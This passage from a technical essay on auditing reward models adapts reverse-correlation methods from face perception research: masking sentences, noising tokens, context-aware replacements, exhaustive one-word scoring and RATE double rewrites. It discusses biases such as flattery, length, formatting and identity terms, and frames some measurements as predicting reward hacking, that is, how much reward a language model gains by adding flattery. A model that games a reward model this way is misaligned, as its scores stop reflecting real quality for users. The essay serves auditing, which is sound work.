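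Gosselin and Schyns had already tried to rule out a change of strategy. They cropped faces to the regions that bubbles had identified as useful and found that people recognised the cropped faces about as well as whole ones. Murray and Gold point out that this result would also occur if people normally used one of several redundant features, since the cropped faces contained all of those features. The cropped faces also had extra contrast in the useful regions, because the researchers had equalised the total contrast across conditions.

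Gosselin and Schyns replied that a linear observer is too simple a model to set standards for research on recognising faces and objects. They also argued that openings one pixel wide would remove the blur, and that dividing by $I_X - I_Y$ would then recover the template wherever the pictures differ. In a new experiment with faces, they found that bubbles and ordinary noise led to roughly similar strategies. They added that people often see objects partly hidden behind other objects.

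Murray and Gold were unconvinced, noting in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns* (2004) that people often use locations where the pictures are identical, such as the fixed line in Ahumada's task with two short lines. Division can't recover the template there, and it magnifies the sampling error where the pictures are nearly identical. They also say that Gosselin and Schyns calculated the classification image in the new face experiment incorrectly. Another experiment in the reply used 400 to 700 tiny openings, which leave some of every feature visible, whereas earlier studies had used about 25 larger ones. In any case, showing that strategies stay the same in one task doesn't refute evidence that they change in another.

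That last point seems right, but it leaves open how often the problem occurs. Royer, Blais and colleagues (2015) studied this in *When less is more* by comparing individuals. If hiding parts of a face forced people to look at it in an unnatural way, skill with whole faces might not help much with bubbles. People who did better with whole faces needed fewer openings. The correlation between skill and number of openings was −0.79, and −0.72 after controlling for general visual and cognitive ability. The researchers concluded that face processing is fairly insensitive to having parts of the face hidden.

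The original study had only 35 participants. *An online replication of the association between face perception abilities* (Côté, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2024) tested 115 people and found correlations of −0.52 and −0.48 in two versions of the task. It describes these as similar in magnitude to the original, but squaring the correlations suggests that the shared variation fell from about 62% to about 25%. *Efficient Eyes* (Côté, Lamontagne and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 people and found correlations of −0.58 for matching identities and −0.26 for judging gender.

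These studies make it unlikely that bubbles measures an unrelated skill, but they don't show whether people use the same parts of a face when they see all of it as when they see only fragments. People who are good at recognizing faces may also be good at using whichever parts are visible, which would produce the same correlation.

### From faces to sentences

For text, an experimenter can split a response into sentences or phrases. On each trial, every part stays with probability $p$ and otherwise disappears. The reward model scores what remains. If $m_i$ is 1 on trials that keep part $i$ and 0 on trials that hide it, the estimated effect of the part is

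$$\hat{\beta}_i = E[r \mid m_i = 1] - E[r \mid m_i = 0]$$

the mean score with the part minus the mean score without it. This is the same calculation as a classification image, with on-off noise in place of Gaussian noise.

Subtraction works better here than Gosselin and Schyns's division because only differences between scores are meaningful. A reward model also gives no right or wrong answers, so the experimenter can't choose $p$ by aiming for 75% accuracy and has to choose it some other way.

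Murray and Gold's first objection also applies to reward models, because hiding parts of a response can only remove what the response already contains. If a response has no flattery, no pattern of openings will reveal whether flattery raises the reward model's score, just as an opening onto blank space could not reveal whether an observer used an illusory edge. An auditor would have to start from responses that contain the features of interest, or from a large and varied set.

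The nearest existing method for text, *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), was designed for training rather than auditing. It gives a language model a share of the score for each part of its response, instead of one number at the end. *SCAR* splits short responses into tokens, medium ones into phrases and long ones into sentences, and has a reward model score subsets of the parts. It then divides the score among the parts with Shapley values, the averaging rule behind the attribution method SHAP.

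Language models trained this way improved faster and reached higher scores than models trained on the final score alone, in tests on sentiment, summarisation and following instructions. This suggests that scores of incomplete responses contain useful information, but it is weaker evidence that each part received accurate credit. Cao and colleagues prove that their method leaves the best possible policy unchanged, so training can still work with some misplaced credit that would mislead an auditor.

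### Two sentences with the same answer

Suppose a response has three sentences. A and B both state the correct answer, and either one earns 2 points, with nothing extra for having both. C is flattery and earns 1 point. The possible scores are:

| Answer sentences kept | Score without C | Score with C |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 |
| A only | 2 | 3 |
| B only | 2 | 3 |
| A and B | 2 | 3 |

At $p = 0.5$ all eight combinations are equally likely. The four scores with A are 2, 3, 2 and 3, which average 2.5. The four without A are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which average 1.5. The effect of A is therefore 1, and B has the same effect by symmetry. The scores with C average 2.5 and those without it 1.5, so C also has an effect of 1. An auditor would conclude that the reward model rewards the flattery as much as each statement of the answer.

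At $p = 0.9$, trials with A always earn the 2 points for the answer. Trials without A earn them only when B is shown, which is 90% of the time, so they average 1.8 points. The effect of A therefore falls to 0.2, as does the effect of B. The effect of C stays at 1 because its point doesn't depend on the other sentences. The flattery now looks five times as important as either statement of the answer, although the reward model and the response haven't changed.

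In general, the effect of A is $2(1-p)$. As $p$ approaches 1, this approaches the effect of deleting A from the complete response, which is zero because B is still there. As $p$ approaches 0, it approaches the effect of showing A alone, which is 2. Both values are correct, but they measure the effect of A with different amounts of the rest of the response shown.

Suppose instead that A and B are two halves of an argument, and the reward model gives the 2 points only when both are shown. The effect of A is then $2p$.

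| Probability of keeping each sentence | Effect of A if either is enough | Effect of A if both are necessary | Effect of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1 |

At $p = 0.5$, the single-sentence effects are identical in both cases, even though the reward model treats the sentences in opposite ways. An auditor who ran only that experiment and looked only at these effects could not tell a repeated answer from a two-step argument.

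Running the experiment at two values of $p$ shows the difference. An effect that shrinks as $p$ rises suggests that other parts can substitute for this one, and an effect that grows suggests that the part needs others to be shown with it. Giving the pair its own weight, as in a second-order kernel, also separates the two cases. In a regression of the score on the mask, the product $m_A m_B$ gets a weight of −2 when either sentence is enough and +2 when both are necessary. This is often practical because a ten-sentence response has only 45 pairs.

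The discs in Murray and Gold's experiment raise much the same problem. People there seem to have changed their strategy between trials, which a reward model can't do. But if two sentences in a response say the same thing, each can still matter when the other is missing, even if it adds nothing to the complete response. Bubbles will therefore give weight to both sentences.

The best $p$ depends on what the auditor wants to know. A high $p$ is more relevant for measuring what a language model would gain by adding flattery to an otherwise complete response. It could be badly misleading for testing whether the correct answer contributes at all, if the response repeats that answer. A high $p$ also leaves few trials in which any given part is hidden, which makes the estimates noisier for the same number of trials.

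### When the damage lowers the score

Reward models learn from complete responses. A text that refers to "the second option" without ever mentioning a first is unlike most of their training data, and its score may drop because the missing sentences make it incoherent. The examples so far have ignored this possibility and treated a response with missing sentences as simply a shorter response.

Suppose hiding any sentence lowers the score by half a point because the response becomes choppy, in addition to removing whatever the sentence's content contributed. Every estimated effect then rises by 0.5, so a filler sentence whose content contributes nothing would appear to add half a point.

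The damage probably depends on which sentence is removed. Removing one that introduces a term can make everything after it confusing, while removing a closing remark may do no harm. If the damage were always the same, an auditor could measure it by including a filler sentence and subtracting its effect from the others. A preference for long responses would also raise the apparent value of every sentence. The reward model would really have that preference, but it wouldn't be for what any particular sentence says.

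Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain why unfamiliar inputs are a problem even for an auditor who only wants to describe one trained model. Training teaches a network how to treat the kind of text it sees, so its output for other text depends more on accidents such as its random starting weights. In their example, a network learns to classify the sentiment of single words, and a researcher then replaces the word with a special mask token. The network never saw that token during this training, so the resulting output reveals little about what the network learned from the data.

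Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe an image classifier that correctly detected a brain tumour in a scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, it switched to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Such errors tended towards the same answer, so averaging over more trials would not remove them.

Several studies suggest that reward models can score incomplete responses somewhat reliably. *InCo-DPO* (2025) scored the first 100 tokens of each response with the reward model ArmoRM, and these scores had a correlation of 0.81 with those of the full responses. That figure is inflated because some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) found, in a test on 50 prompts, that the correlation rose steadily as an older reward model received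 more of the response. But the opening of a response is still normal text that stops early, and scores may be less reliable for a response that is missing its second, fifth and sixth sentences.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed larger pieces from the input to reward models that judge solutions to maths problems. They took out the question, the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer. Removing the question generally changed the scores least, and leaving only the final answer changed them most.

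Xu and colleagues also used the scores to pick the best of four solutions. With intact inputs, this raised average accuracy across four sets of problems from 64.4% to 66.2%. Hiding the question from the reward model lowered accuracy to 65.3%, and hiding the first half of each solution lowered it back to 64.4%. They conclude that the reward models' scores depend more on whether a solution is coherent than on whether it answers the question. The results for missing steps are harder to interpret, because a careful human marker would also be less sure of a solution with half its steps gone. The change in score reflects both the lost evidence and the damage to the text, and this experiment can't separate them.

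### Deleting, blanking and replacing

The simplest way to hide a sentence is to delete it and close the gap. Deleting whole sentences works better than deleting single words because the remaining sentences are at least grammatical. Deletion also shortens the response, so a preference for length affects every estimate.

Cao and colleagues fill the positions of hidden parts with blank tokens (empty spaces). This should preserve more of the layout, but a long run of spaces is itself odd text. They acknowledge that scoring partial responses "requires careful consideration". An experimenter with access to the network's internals can instead leave the original tokens in place and block the network from attending to them.

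Fluent replacement fills the gap with new text from a language model. Cao and colleagues describe this as the ideal, averaging over many possible completions, but they used spaces because that was more practical. The result reads normally, but the experiment now measures a sentence's advantage over what the language model would have written there. If the language model usually flatters the user, it may replace one flattering sentence with another, and the estimated effect of flattery will be close to zero. It may also copy the answer from sentence B back into the gap left by sentence A.

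Hase and colleagues compared these approaches on text classifiers built from BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how much accuracy fell, assuming it would fall less on more familiar inputs. Blocking attention and inserting a mask token worked best. Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention on one dataset. Averaging over fluent replacements was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

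That ranking may not hold for reward models. BERT and RoBERTa saw mask tokens in their original training, while most reward models come from language models that did not. Fluent replacements may also have lowered accuracy by adding misleading evidence, such as the wrong adjective in "the film was ___", rather than by making the text look unfamiliar. Sridhar and colleagues, who included a more recent language model in their tests, also found that replacement methods gave inconsistent results.

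Another approach is to train the model on incomplete text. Hase and colleagues added copies of the training examples with most of the tokens hidden. Accuracy on intact text fell by only 0.7 points on average, accuracy on text with hidden tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of hiding method almost stopped mattering. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) similarly trains a reward model on partial as well as complete responses, so that its scores for the two are consistent. This could help a company building a new reward model, but an auditor who retrains an existing one would be studying a different model from the one in use.

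Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's outputs without changing the model. They fit a linear adjustment that makes predictions on damaged inputs match those on complete ones, with a separate adjustment for each share of the input hidden. This often worked better than retraining. But they tested models that choose among several answers, where the adjustment can shift weight from one answer to another. A reward model returns a single number, so when the same share of each input is hidden, the method could only rescale or shift all the scores together. An auditor could not use it to determine whether a particular sentence mattered for its content or for holding the text together.

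A practical compromise is to hide whole sentences, keep $p$ high, and repeat the experiment with a second way of hiding them. Murray and Gold similarly suggested varying the contrast of each pixel in a picture by about 10%, so that the whole picture stays visible. At $p = 0.9$, a ten-sentence response loses one sentence on average and stays intact on about 35% of trials. At $p = 0.5$, it loses five on average and stays intact on about one trial in a thousand. The drawback of a high $p$ is that it makes repeated content look unimportant. When an auditor suspects repetition, hiding the two similar sentences together on some trials is probably better than lowering $p$ for the whole response.

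## Changing words and tokens at random

Hiding parts of a response shows only the effects of what the response already contains. Noise in a picture can also suggest things that weren't there, such as a darker eyebrow. To get the same benefit with text, an experimenter has to introduce new words.

Text has no direct counterpart to pixel noise, because a word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary, but the number is only a label, so adding 1 to the number for "good" gives an unrelated token. Almost every random string of tokens is gibberish, whereas random pixels still make a picture that an observer can judge. A word's effect also depends heavily on its neighbours. "Bad" is criticism and "not bad" is mild praise, so an average over random neighbours could give "bad" a weight that is right for neither.

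### Noise on token embeddings

A network turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (4,096 in the open model Mistral 7B). An experimenter can add Gaussian noise to those numbers, and reverse correlation again gives the average gradient of the score. But anyone who can add noise to the embeddings can usually compute that gradient directly.

The noise also doesn't correspond to any change in wording. With 4,096 numbers, noise of standard deviation $s$ in each one moves the embedding a distance of about $64s$, because 64 is the square root of 4,096. In so many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction of any particular word. Suppose "great" lies a distance $D$ from "good", and noise moves the embedding of "good" by a distance $L$. Its new distance from "great" is then about

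$$\sqrt{D^2 + L^2}$$

which is more than $D$. The embedding has moved away from "good" without getting noticeably closer to any other word. The estimated weights would describe how the score changes at points that no text can reach.

Small noise is also hard to define. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, counted how many other tokens lie within a given distance of each token in four open language models. If the embeddings lay on a smooth surface, the count would grow with distance in a regular way. In all four models, it grew irregularly around some tokens, many of them word fragments. The same amount of noise may therefore have a much larger effect on some tokens than on others.

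*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares embedding noise with real word swaps. Activation patching damages a prompt and then restores one internal component at a time to see which components bring back the right answer. Zhang and Nanda damaged prompts either with large Gaussian noise or by swapping a key phrase for a related one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the largest effect was two to five times as big with noise as with swaps. In another test, noise made one component look harmful that earlier work had found helpful. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states that never occur in normal use, though they call their evidence for this tentative. Smaller noise would probably do less damage, but it would also bring the result closer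 to an ordinary gradient.

### Random tokens from the vocabulary

The experimenter could also keep each token with probability $p$ and otherwise replace it with one drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. A full classification image would then need a weight for every token at every position. For a response of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, that is 12.8 million weights, and almost none of those token-position pairs would occur in a realistic number of trials. The experimenter would have to estimate one weight per position instead, equal to the mean score when the original token is kept minus the mean score when it is replaced.

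This weight measures how much better the original token is than a typical entry in the vocabulary. Typical entries include pieces of words, other alphabets, fragments of code and emoji, so most replacements break the text and affect scores in the same way as a badly chosen deletion. A full stop might get a large weight merely because nearly any other token in its place makes the sentence unreadable.

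Making the changes rare helps only a little. If each token has a 5% chance of replacement, a 100-token response has five tokens replaced on average and stays intact on about 0.6% of trials. With a 1% chance, it stays intact on 37% of trials, but each replacement is still probably nonsense. Random tokens could help test whether a reward model detects corrupted text, but they seem a poor way to find out what it rewards in good text.

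### Words that fit the context

A language model can supply replacements that make sense. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, developed this for text classifiers. For each position, they ask BERT how likely every word in its vocabulary is to appear there, given the rest of the sentence. They then average the classifier's output over those words, weighted by likelihood. Applied to a reward model, the effect of token $i$ in response $y$ would be

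$$\text{effect}_i = r(x, y) - \sum_{v} P(v \mid y_{-i})\; r(x, y_{i \to v})$$

where $y_{-i}$ is the response without token $i$ and $y_{i \to v}$ is the response with $v$ in its place.

In their example, a classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a blank token lowered this to 0.890, as if the comma itself made the sentence more positive. Replacing it with "a" left the probability almost unchanged at 0.977. Replacing it with "not" lowered the probability to 0.457, but BERT gave "not" a likelihood of only 0.002 in that position, so it hardly affected the average.

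A word's measured effect can depend more on what replaces it than on the word itself. Suppose a reward model gives 3.0 to a response that calls a plan "brilliant". The likely alternatives are "good" (probability 0.6, score 2.5), "great" (0.3, 2.9) and "bad" (0.1, 1.0). Their weighted average score is 2.47, so "brilliant" has an effect of 0.53. If random tokens are used instead and lower the score to −1 on average, the effect is 4. Only the smaller figure is a good guide to how much reward a language model would gain by choosing "brilliant" over the words it might otherwise use.

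The method can also pick up effects that deletion misses. In a review that called a film "a bit disappointing", Kim and colleagues found that "bit" counted against the negative verdict, because likely alternatives such as "very" would have made the criticism stronger. Blanking the word did not reveal this effect.

Across 500 explanations, words that people had marked as neutral got an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when Kim and colleagues used blanks. Part of that improvement may come from the formula, which includes the original word in the average. If BERT gives that word a probability of 0.95, the formula shrinks its effect to a twentieth of its advantage over the other candidates, so predictable words like "of" will get low weights whatever the classifier does with them. An auditor could leave the original word out of the average to study predictable words. The ten highest-scoring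 words in each sentence included 72% of the words people had marked as positive, against 64% with blanks, which is better evidence of improvement.

Changing several words at once causes another problem if a language model picks each replacement to suit the previous ones. The changes are then no longer independent, which brings back the correlations that distort classification images of natural stimuli. An experimenter can avoid this by choosing one alternative for each position in advance, based on the intact response, and then flipping a separate coin for each position to decide whether to use it. Some combinations will clash, such as "he" in one sentence and "her" in the next, so the coins should be weighted towards the original words.

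Even replacements that preserve meaning can change the score. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) paraphrased prompts and responses and checked whether reward models still scored the better response higher. For a reward model with standard training, accuracy fell by 4.9 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the type of task. It fell by 9.1 to 21.9 points under their other changes, which ranged from typos and a single deleted word to deliberate traps. These results are for whole pairs of texts, so they don't measure the effect of one synonym, but they suggest that a word's estimated effect will partly reflect spelling, rhythm or formatting. The reward model does respond to these features, so including their effect isn't an error in the estimate, but an auditor could easily mistake it for a response to meaning.

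### Scoring every one-word answer

When responses are short enough, researchers can score every possible one instead of sampling. Christian and colleagues did this for all one-token answers to their "greatest thing ever" question. Their ten reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and came from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Some are based on Gemma 2, Google's family of open language models, and the rest on Meta's Llama 3 family.

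Two models from the same developer gave quite different results. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36, and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to scraps of code.

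To compare reward models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. They had the reward models score the site's items as answers to a prompt asking for the greatest "thing, person, or concept". The average rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between two reward models was 0.55, so they put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time. The average correlation between a reward model and the website's users was 0.29, which corresponds to agreement on about 65% of pairs. Some disagreement is expected because the users saw pictures and answered a slightly different question.

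In all ten models, most tokens got low scores and a few got much higher ones. This probably reflects the vocabulary as much as the models, since most tokens would be bad answers to any question. Comparing real words is more informative. More positive words scored higher, and in eight of the ten models, scores rose more steeply among positive words than among negative ones. Those eight models therefore distinguished good answers from very good ones more sharply than bad answers from very bad ones.

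When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher. On average, the steeper slope also moved to the negative words, though only five of the ten models showed this shift. The new ranking was not a simple reversal, since many tokens scored poorly on both questions and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. A word's effect depends on the question, so a single weight for each word would not capture it.

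The evidence that reward models overvalue common words is mixed. Christian and colleagues tested whether scores rose with a word's frequency in English, then repeated the test after adjusting for how positive each word was.

| Question | Models favouring common words | After adjusting for positivity |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
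| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

For the "best" question, most of the apparent preference disappears. The "worst" result is harder to explain this way. Christian and colleagues suspect that it comes from the base models, which learn to predict common words. Even scoring every token doesn't randomise how common a word is, so some other property of common words could still explain the pattern.

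The low scores for identity groups are the most worrying result. The website's users ranked "Black people" around 203rd of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models' average rank was 6,591st. Christian and colleagues suggest that such terms appear often in the harmful responses that annotators reject, so training lowers the term's own score. A search for low-scoring short answers supports this, since "Jews" turned up in answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. A model that had learned hostility to the group should have scored the word highly as an answer to "worst". A low score for "worst" is correct, because naming any group of people as the worst thing ever is a terrible answer. The low score for "greatest" looks more like a penalty on mentioning the group at all, which could still do harm if it teaches language models to avoid the subject.

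### Values inherited from the base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated why one model favoured "love" and another "freedom". They used a dictionary from psychology that sorts words into agency (individual goals, as in "success") and communion (relationships, as in "friends"). They scored these words with ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

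On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

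The base models showed the same difference before any reward training. To measure it, Christian and colleagues treated the change from one language model to another as if a reward had caused it. In theory, training a model on a reward multiplies the probability of each answer by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward. The logarithm of the ratio of two models' probabilities therefore acts as a reward, up to scale and a constant. Very unlikely tokens can have huge ratios, so the researchers weighted each one by its average probability:

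$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is the answer's probability under the Gemma model and $q$ is its probability under the Llama model. An answer with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5 scores 0.32. A junk token whose probability rises from a trillionth to a billionth has a much larger ratio but scores almost zero. "Freedom" ranked above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters.

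These comparisons can't rule out other differences between the developers' training methods, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. Even with that many, a reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, kept its stronger leaning towards communion.

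Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a bad answer, so this is not obviously a bias in the sense of a preference people would reject. It does mean an auditor shouldn't assume that results for one reward model hold for another, even if both learned from the same human judgements.

### A few words in front of a response

Experiments on full responses can change a few chosen words and leave the rest alone. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025), the researchers trained reward models on Reddit answers, using upvotes as the record of what people preferred. They then put short statements such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of the answers. Their first measure compares two copies of one answer that differ only in the prefix:

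$$\omega = \frac{\text{answers for which prefix 1 wins}}{\text{all answers}} - 0.5$$

For a reward model built on Llama 2 and trained on legal advice, the prefix "I am a woman." scored higher than no prefix 98.8% of the time and higher than "I am a man." 90.5% of the time. "I am a man." also scored higher than no prefix 93% of the time, so adding any personal statement may account for much of the effect. "I am black." scored higher than "I am white." 79% of the time.

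These figures measure how consistent the preference is but not how large it is. A prefix that added a hundredth of a point to every answer would win every comparison but rarely matter in practice. The second measure therefore adds prefixes to pairs of different answers and checks whether the reward model still picks the one people preferred. Without prefixes, the model's accuracy was 79%. With "I am a woman." in front of the worse answer only, accuracy fell by 18 points, so the prefix often outweighed the difference in quality between the answers. The preference also depended on the training data. Models trained on Anthropic's dataset of machine-written responses favoured answers with no gender prefix.

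Kumar and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to the preference data. The seven base models they tested had different leanings before reward training and similar ones afterwards. This seems to conflict with the finding that values carry over from the base model. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since the Reddit datasets had only around 10,000 examples each. One possible explanation is that upvotes carried a strong signal about personal statements, while ordinary preference data contains little evidence about whether love is better than freedom. A base model's leanings would then last longest where annotators' choices provide no signal to change them.

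Adding random prefixes to the training data greatly reduced the effect on accuracy and barely changed performance on normal answers. But the method requires someone to suspect a particular prefix. Random substitution could in principle find one nobody had thought of, but it would be very unlikely to produce "I am a woman."

### From one word to a full response

One-word scores are exact, but they may not predict the scores of longer text well. When Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring three-token answers, they found that "LOVE" with a pair of asterisks on each side scored 9.0 in the same Gemma-based model, while the word alone scored 4.6. Adding the asterisks, which mark bold text in Markdown, raised the score by 4.4 points, whereas the top twenty or so single tokens all scored within 0.7 points of each other, between 3.9 and 4.6.

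Tests with full sentences also complicate the results on identity groups. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models and looked closely at five, two of which were also in the original one-word study. Given a choice between a stereotype and its opposite, leading reward models tended to favour the opposite for race and religion but the stereotype for gender and profession. A low score for the name of a racial group therefore doesn't imply that a reward model favours racist sentences. The one-word test could also miss the gender stereotypes, which depend on how words combine.

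The wording of the prompt can also matter a great deal. In one test, a reward model had to give the higher score to the morally acceptable of two short accounts. One large model got 39% right with a generic question and 99.6% right when the prompt stated the task. Christian and colleagues found consistent results across their 54 questions, but these were all close variants of one question.

*Reward Model Perspectives* offers some evidence that broader patterns can be more stable. Elle (2025) had seven reward models score the answer options in opinion surveys and compared the results with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The overall match with people depended mostly on the model, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was broadly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Part of that similarity could come from the surveys, because a group with evenly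 divided opinions will be fairly close to many different sets of scores.

One-word results are probably best used to suggest what to test in longer responses, which are too numerous to test exhaustively. At 10,000 scores a second, scoring all $128{,}000^2$ (about 16 billion) two-token responses would take 19 days, and scoring all three-token responses would take more than 6,000 years.

It is still possible to score every single-token change to one existing response. A 100-token response has about 12.8 million such variants, and scoring them all would give the exact effect of each change while the rest of the response stays the same. This would miss effects that need two changes at once, and few of the variants would alter a property of the whole response, such as its tone.

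## Changing whole attributes by rewriting responses

A response can be flattering or vague without any one word causing this, so an experimenter who changes one token at a time could easily miss these attributes. To study one, the experimenter can have a language model rewrite the response with more or less of it, then compare the reward model's scores.

The original and the rewrite should form a counterfactual pair, differing only in the attribute being tested. But a language model that shortens an answer will often also correct its spelling and tidy its layout, and the reward model may respond to those changes. Reber and colleagues designed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators; ICML 2025) to remove much of this error by rewriting each response twice.

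### One rewrite or two

Let $w_i$ be 1 if response $y_i$ has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let $r(y_i)$ be its score, leaving out the prompt to keep the formulas short. The naive estimate is the simple difference in averages from the film review example:

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} r(y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} r(y_i)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of responses with and without the attribute.

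Now write $\text{Re}(y, w)$ for the text a language model returns when asked to rewrite $y$ so that the attribute has the value $w$. The single-rewrite estimate compares each response with its rewrite and averages the differences:

$$\tilde{\delta}_i = \begin{cases} r(y_i) - r(\text{Re}(y_i,0)) & \text{if } w_i = 1 \\ r(\text{Re}(y_i,1)) - r(y_i) & \text{if } w_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

RATE asks the language model to rewrite the rewrite, restoring the attribute's original value, and ignores the score of the original response:

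$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} r(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,0),1)) - r(\text{Re}(y_i,0)) & \text{if } w_i = 1 \\ r(\text{Re}(y_i,1)) - r(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,1),0)) & \text{if } w_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

Two reviews from the experiment with typos and opening vowels show the difference. The attribute is starting with a vowel.

| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of rewrite | Single-rewrite effect | Double-rewrite effect |
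|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

In the first review, the single-rewrite effect comes entirely from corrected typos, which don't contribute to the double-rewrite effect. The second review opened with "My girlfriend", which became "An ex-girlfriend" after one rewrite and "My ex-girlfriend" after two. The unrequested "ex" therefore remained after both rewrites, but it hardly affected the score. Averaged over the two reviews, the effect is −1.0 with one rewrite and −0.05 with two, while the naive estimate is −2.4.

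Reber and colleagues also average the effect separately over responses that originally had the attribute and responses that originally lacked it, and the two averages can differ considerably. The second is probably more useful for predicting reward hacking, because it measures how much reward a language model would gain by adding the attribute.

### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is unbiased under two assumptions. They divide a response into the attribute $W$, the features $Z$ that rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and the features $\xi$ that it might change (such as spelling).

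The first assumption is that the errors do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Each rewrite draws new values of $\xi$ from the same distribution, whether the language model is adding the attribute or removing it. The second is that these features add to the score without interacting with the rest:

$$r = a(W, Z) + b(\xi)$$

For a response that starts with the attribute, write $\xi'$ for the spelling and layout after the first rewrite and $\xi''$ for those after the second. The double-rewrite difference is then

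$$\big[a(1,Z) + b(\xi'')\big] - \big[a(0,Z) + b(\xi')\big]$$

Since $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ come from the same distribution, the two $b$ terms cancel on average, leaving the true effect, $a(1,Z) - a(0,Z)$. If scores are bounded and the responses are independent samples, the typical error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses.

The single-rewrite difference uses $b(\xi)$, from the original response, in place of $b(\xi'')$, so it includes how much the original's spelling and layout fall short of the language model's usual standard. For responses that start without the attribute, this error has the opposite sign. If half the responses have the attribute and both halves are equally untidy, the errors cancel in the overall average. They don't cancel when typos are more common in one half, which explains why the single-rewrite estimate became less accurate as the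 researchers added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel.

Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. Suppose a reward model adds one point for flattery in polished text and nothing in sloppy text. If the language model polishes everything it rewrites, RATE would estimate an effect of one point, even for sloppy responses that would gain nothing from flattery alone. This may not matter much to an auditor, because the responses a reward model scores in training come from language models and are usually polished already.

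The first assumption seems more troublesome. In one of Reber and colleagues' sample rewrites, an answer listed what a criminal justice degree is "able to" prepare someone for. Asked to make the sentiment negative, the language model changed this to "unable to", and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite restored the meaning, and the score rose to 0.109. The double-rewrite effect of positive sentiment is therefore 0.070, but the negative version no longer answers the question. Rewriting twice can't correct this, because only the negative version has the problem.

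### Tests with a known answer

The film-review test was one of three in which Reber and colleagues deliberately introduced a misleading correlation. In another, they used a small sentiment classifier in place of a reward model. The length of a review should hardly affect whether the classifier labels it positive. They selected 9,374 reviews at a time, gradually raising the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100% and lowering the share of negative reviews that were long to match. The naive estimate of length's effect changed a great deal. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards and the RATE estimate did not.

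The third test measured how much helpfulness affects the scores of the reward model ArmoRM. It used 5,148 responses, and the researchers varied how often the helpful ones were also complex. Nobody knew the true effect, but it shouldn't depend on the mix of responses. The naive estimate rose as the correlation between helpfulness and complexity became stronger, while RATE's estimate stayed close to constant.

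These are good tests of whether RATE resists correlations in the data, but weaker tests of whether a rewrite changes the attribute the experimenter intended, because starting with a vowel is much easier to define than helpfulness.

### How much length bias is left

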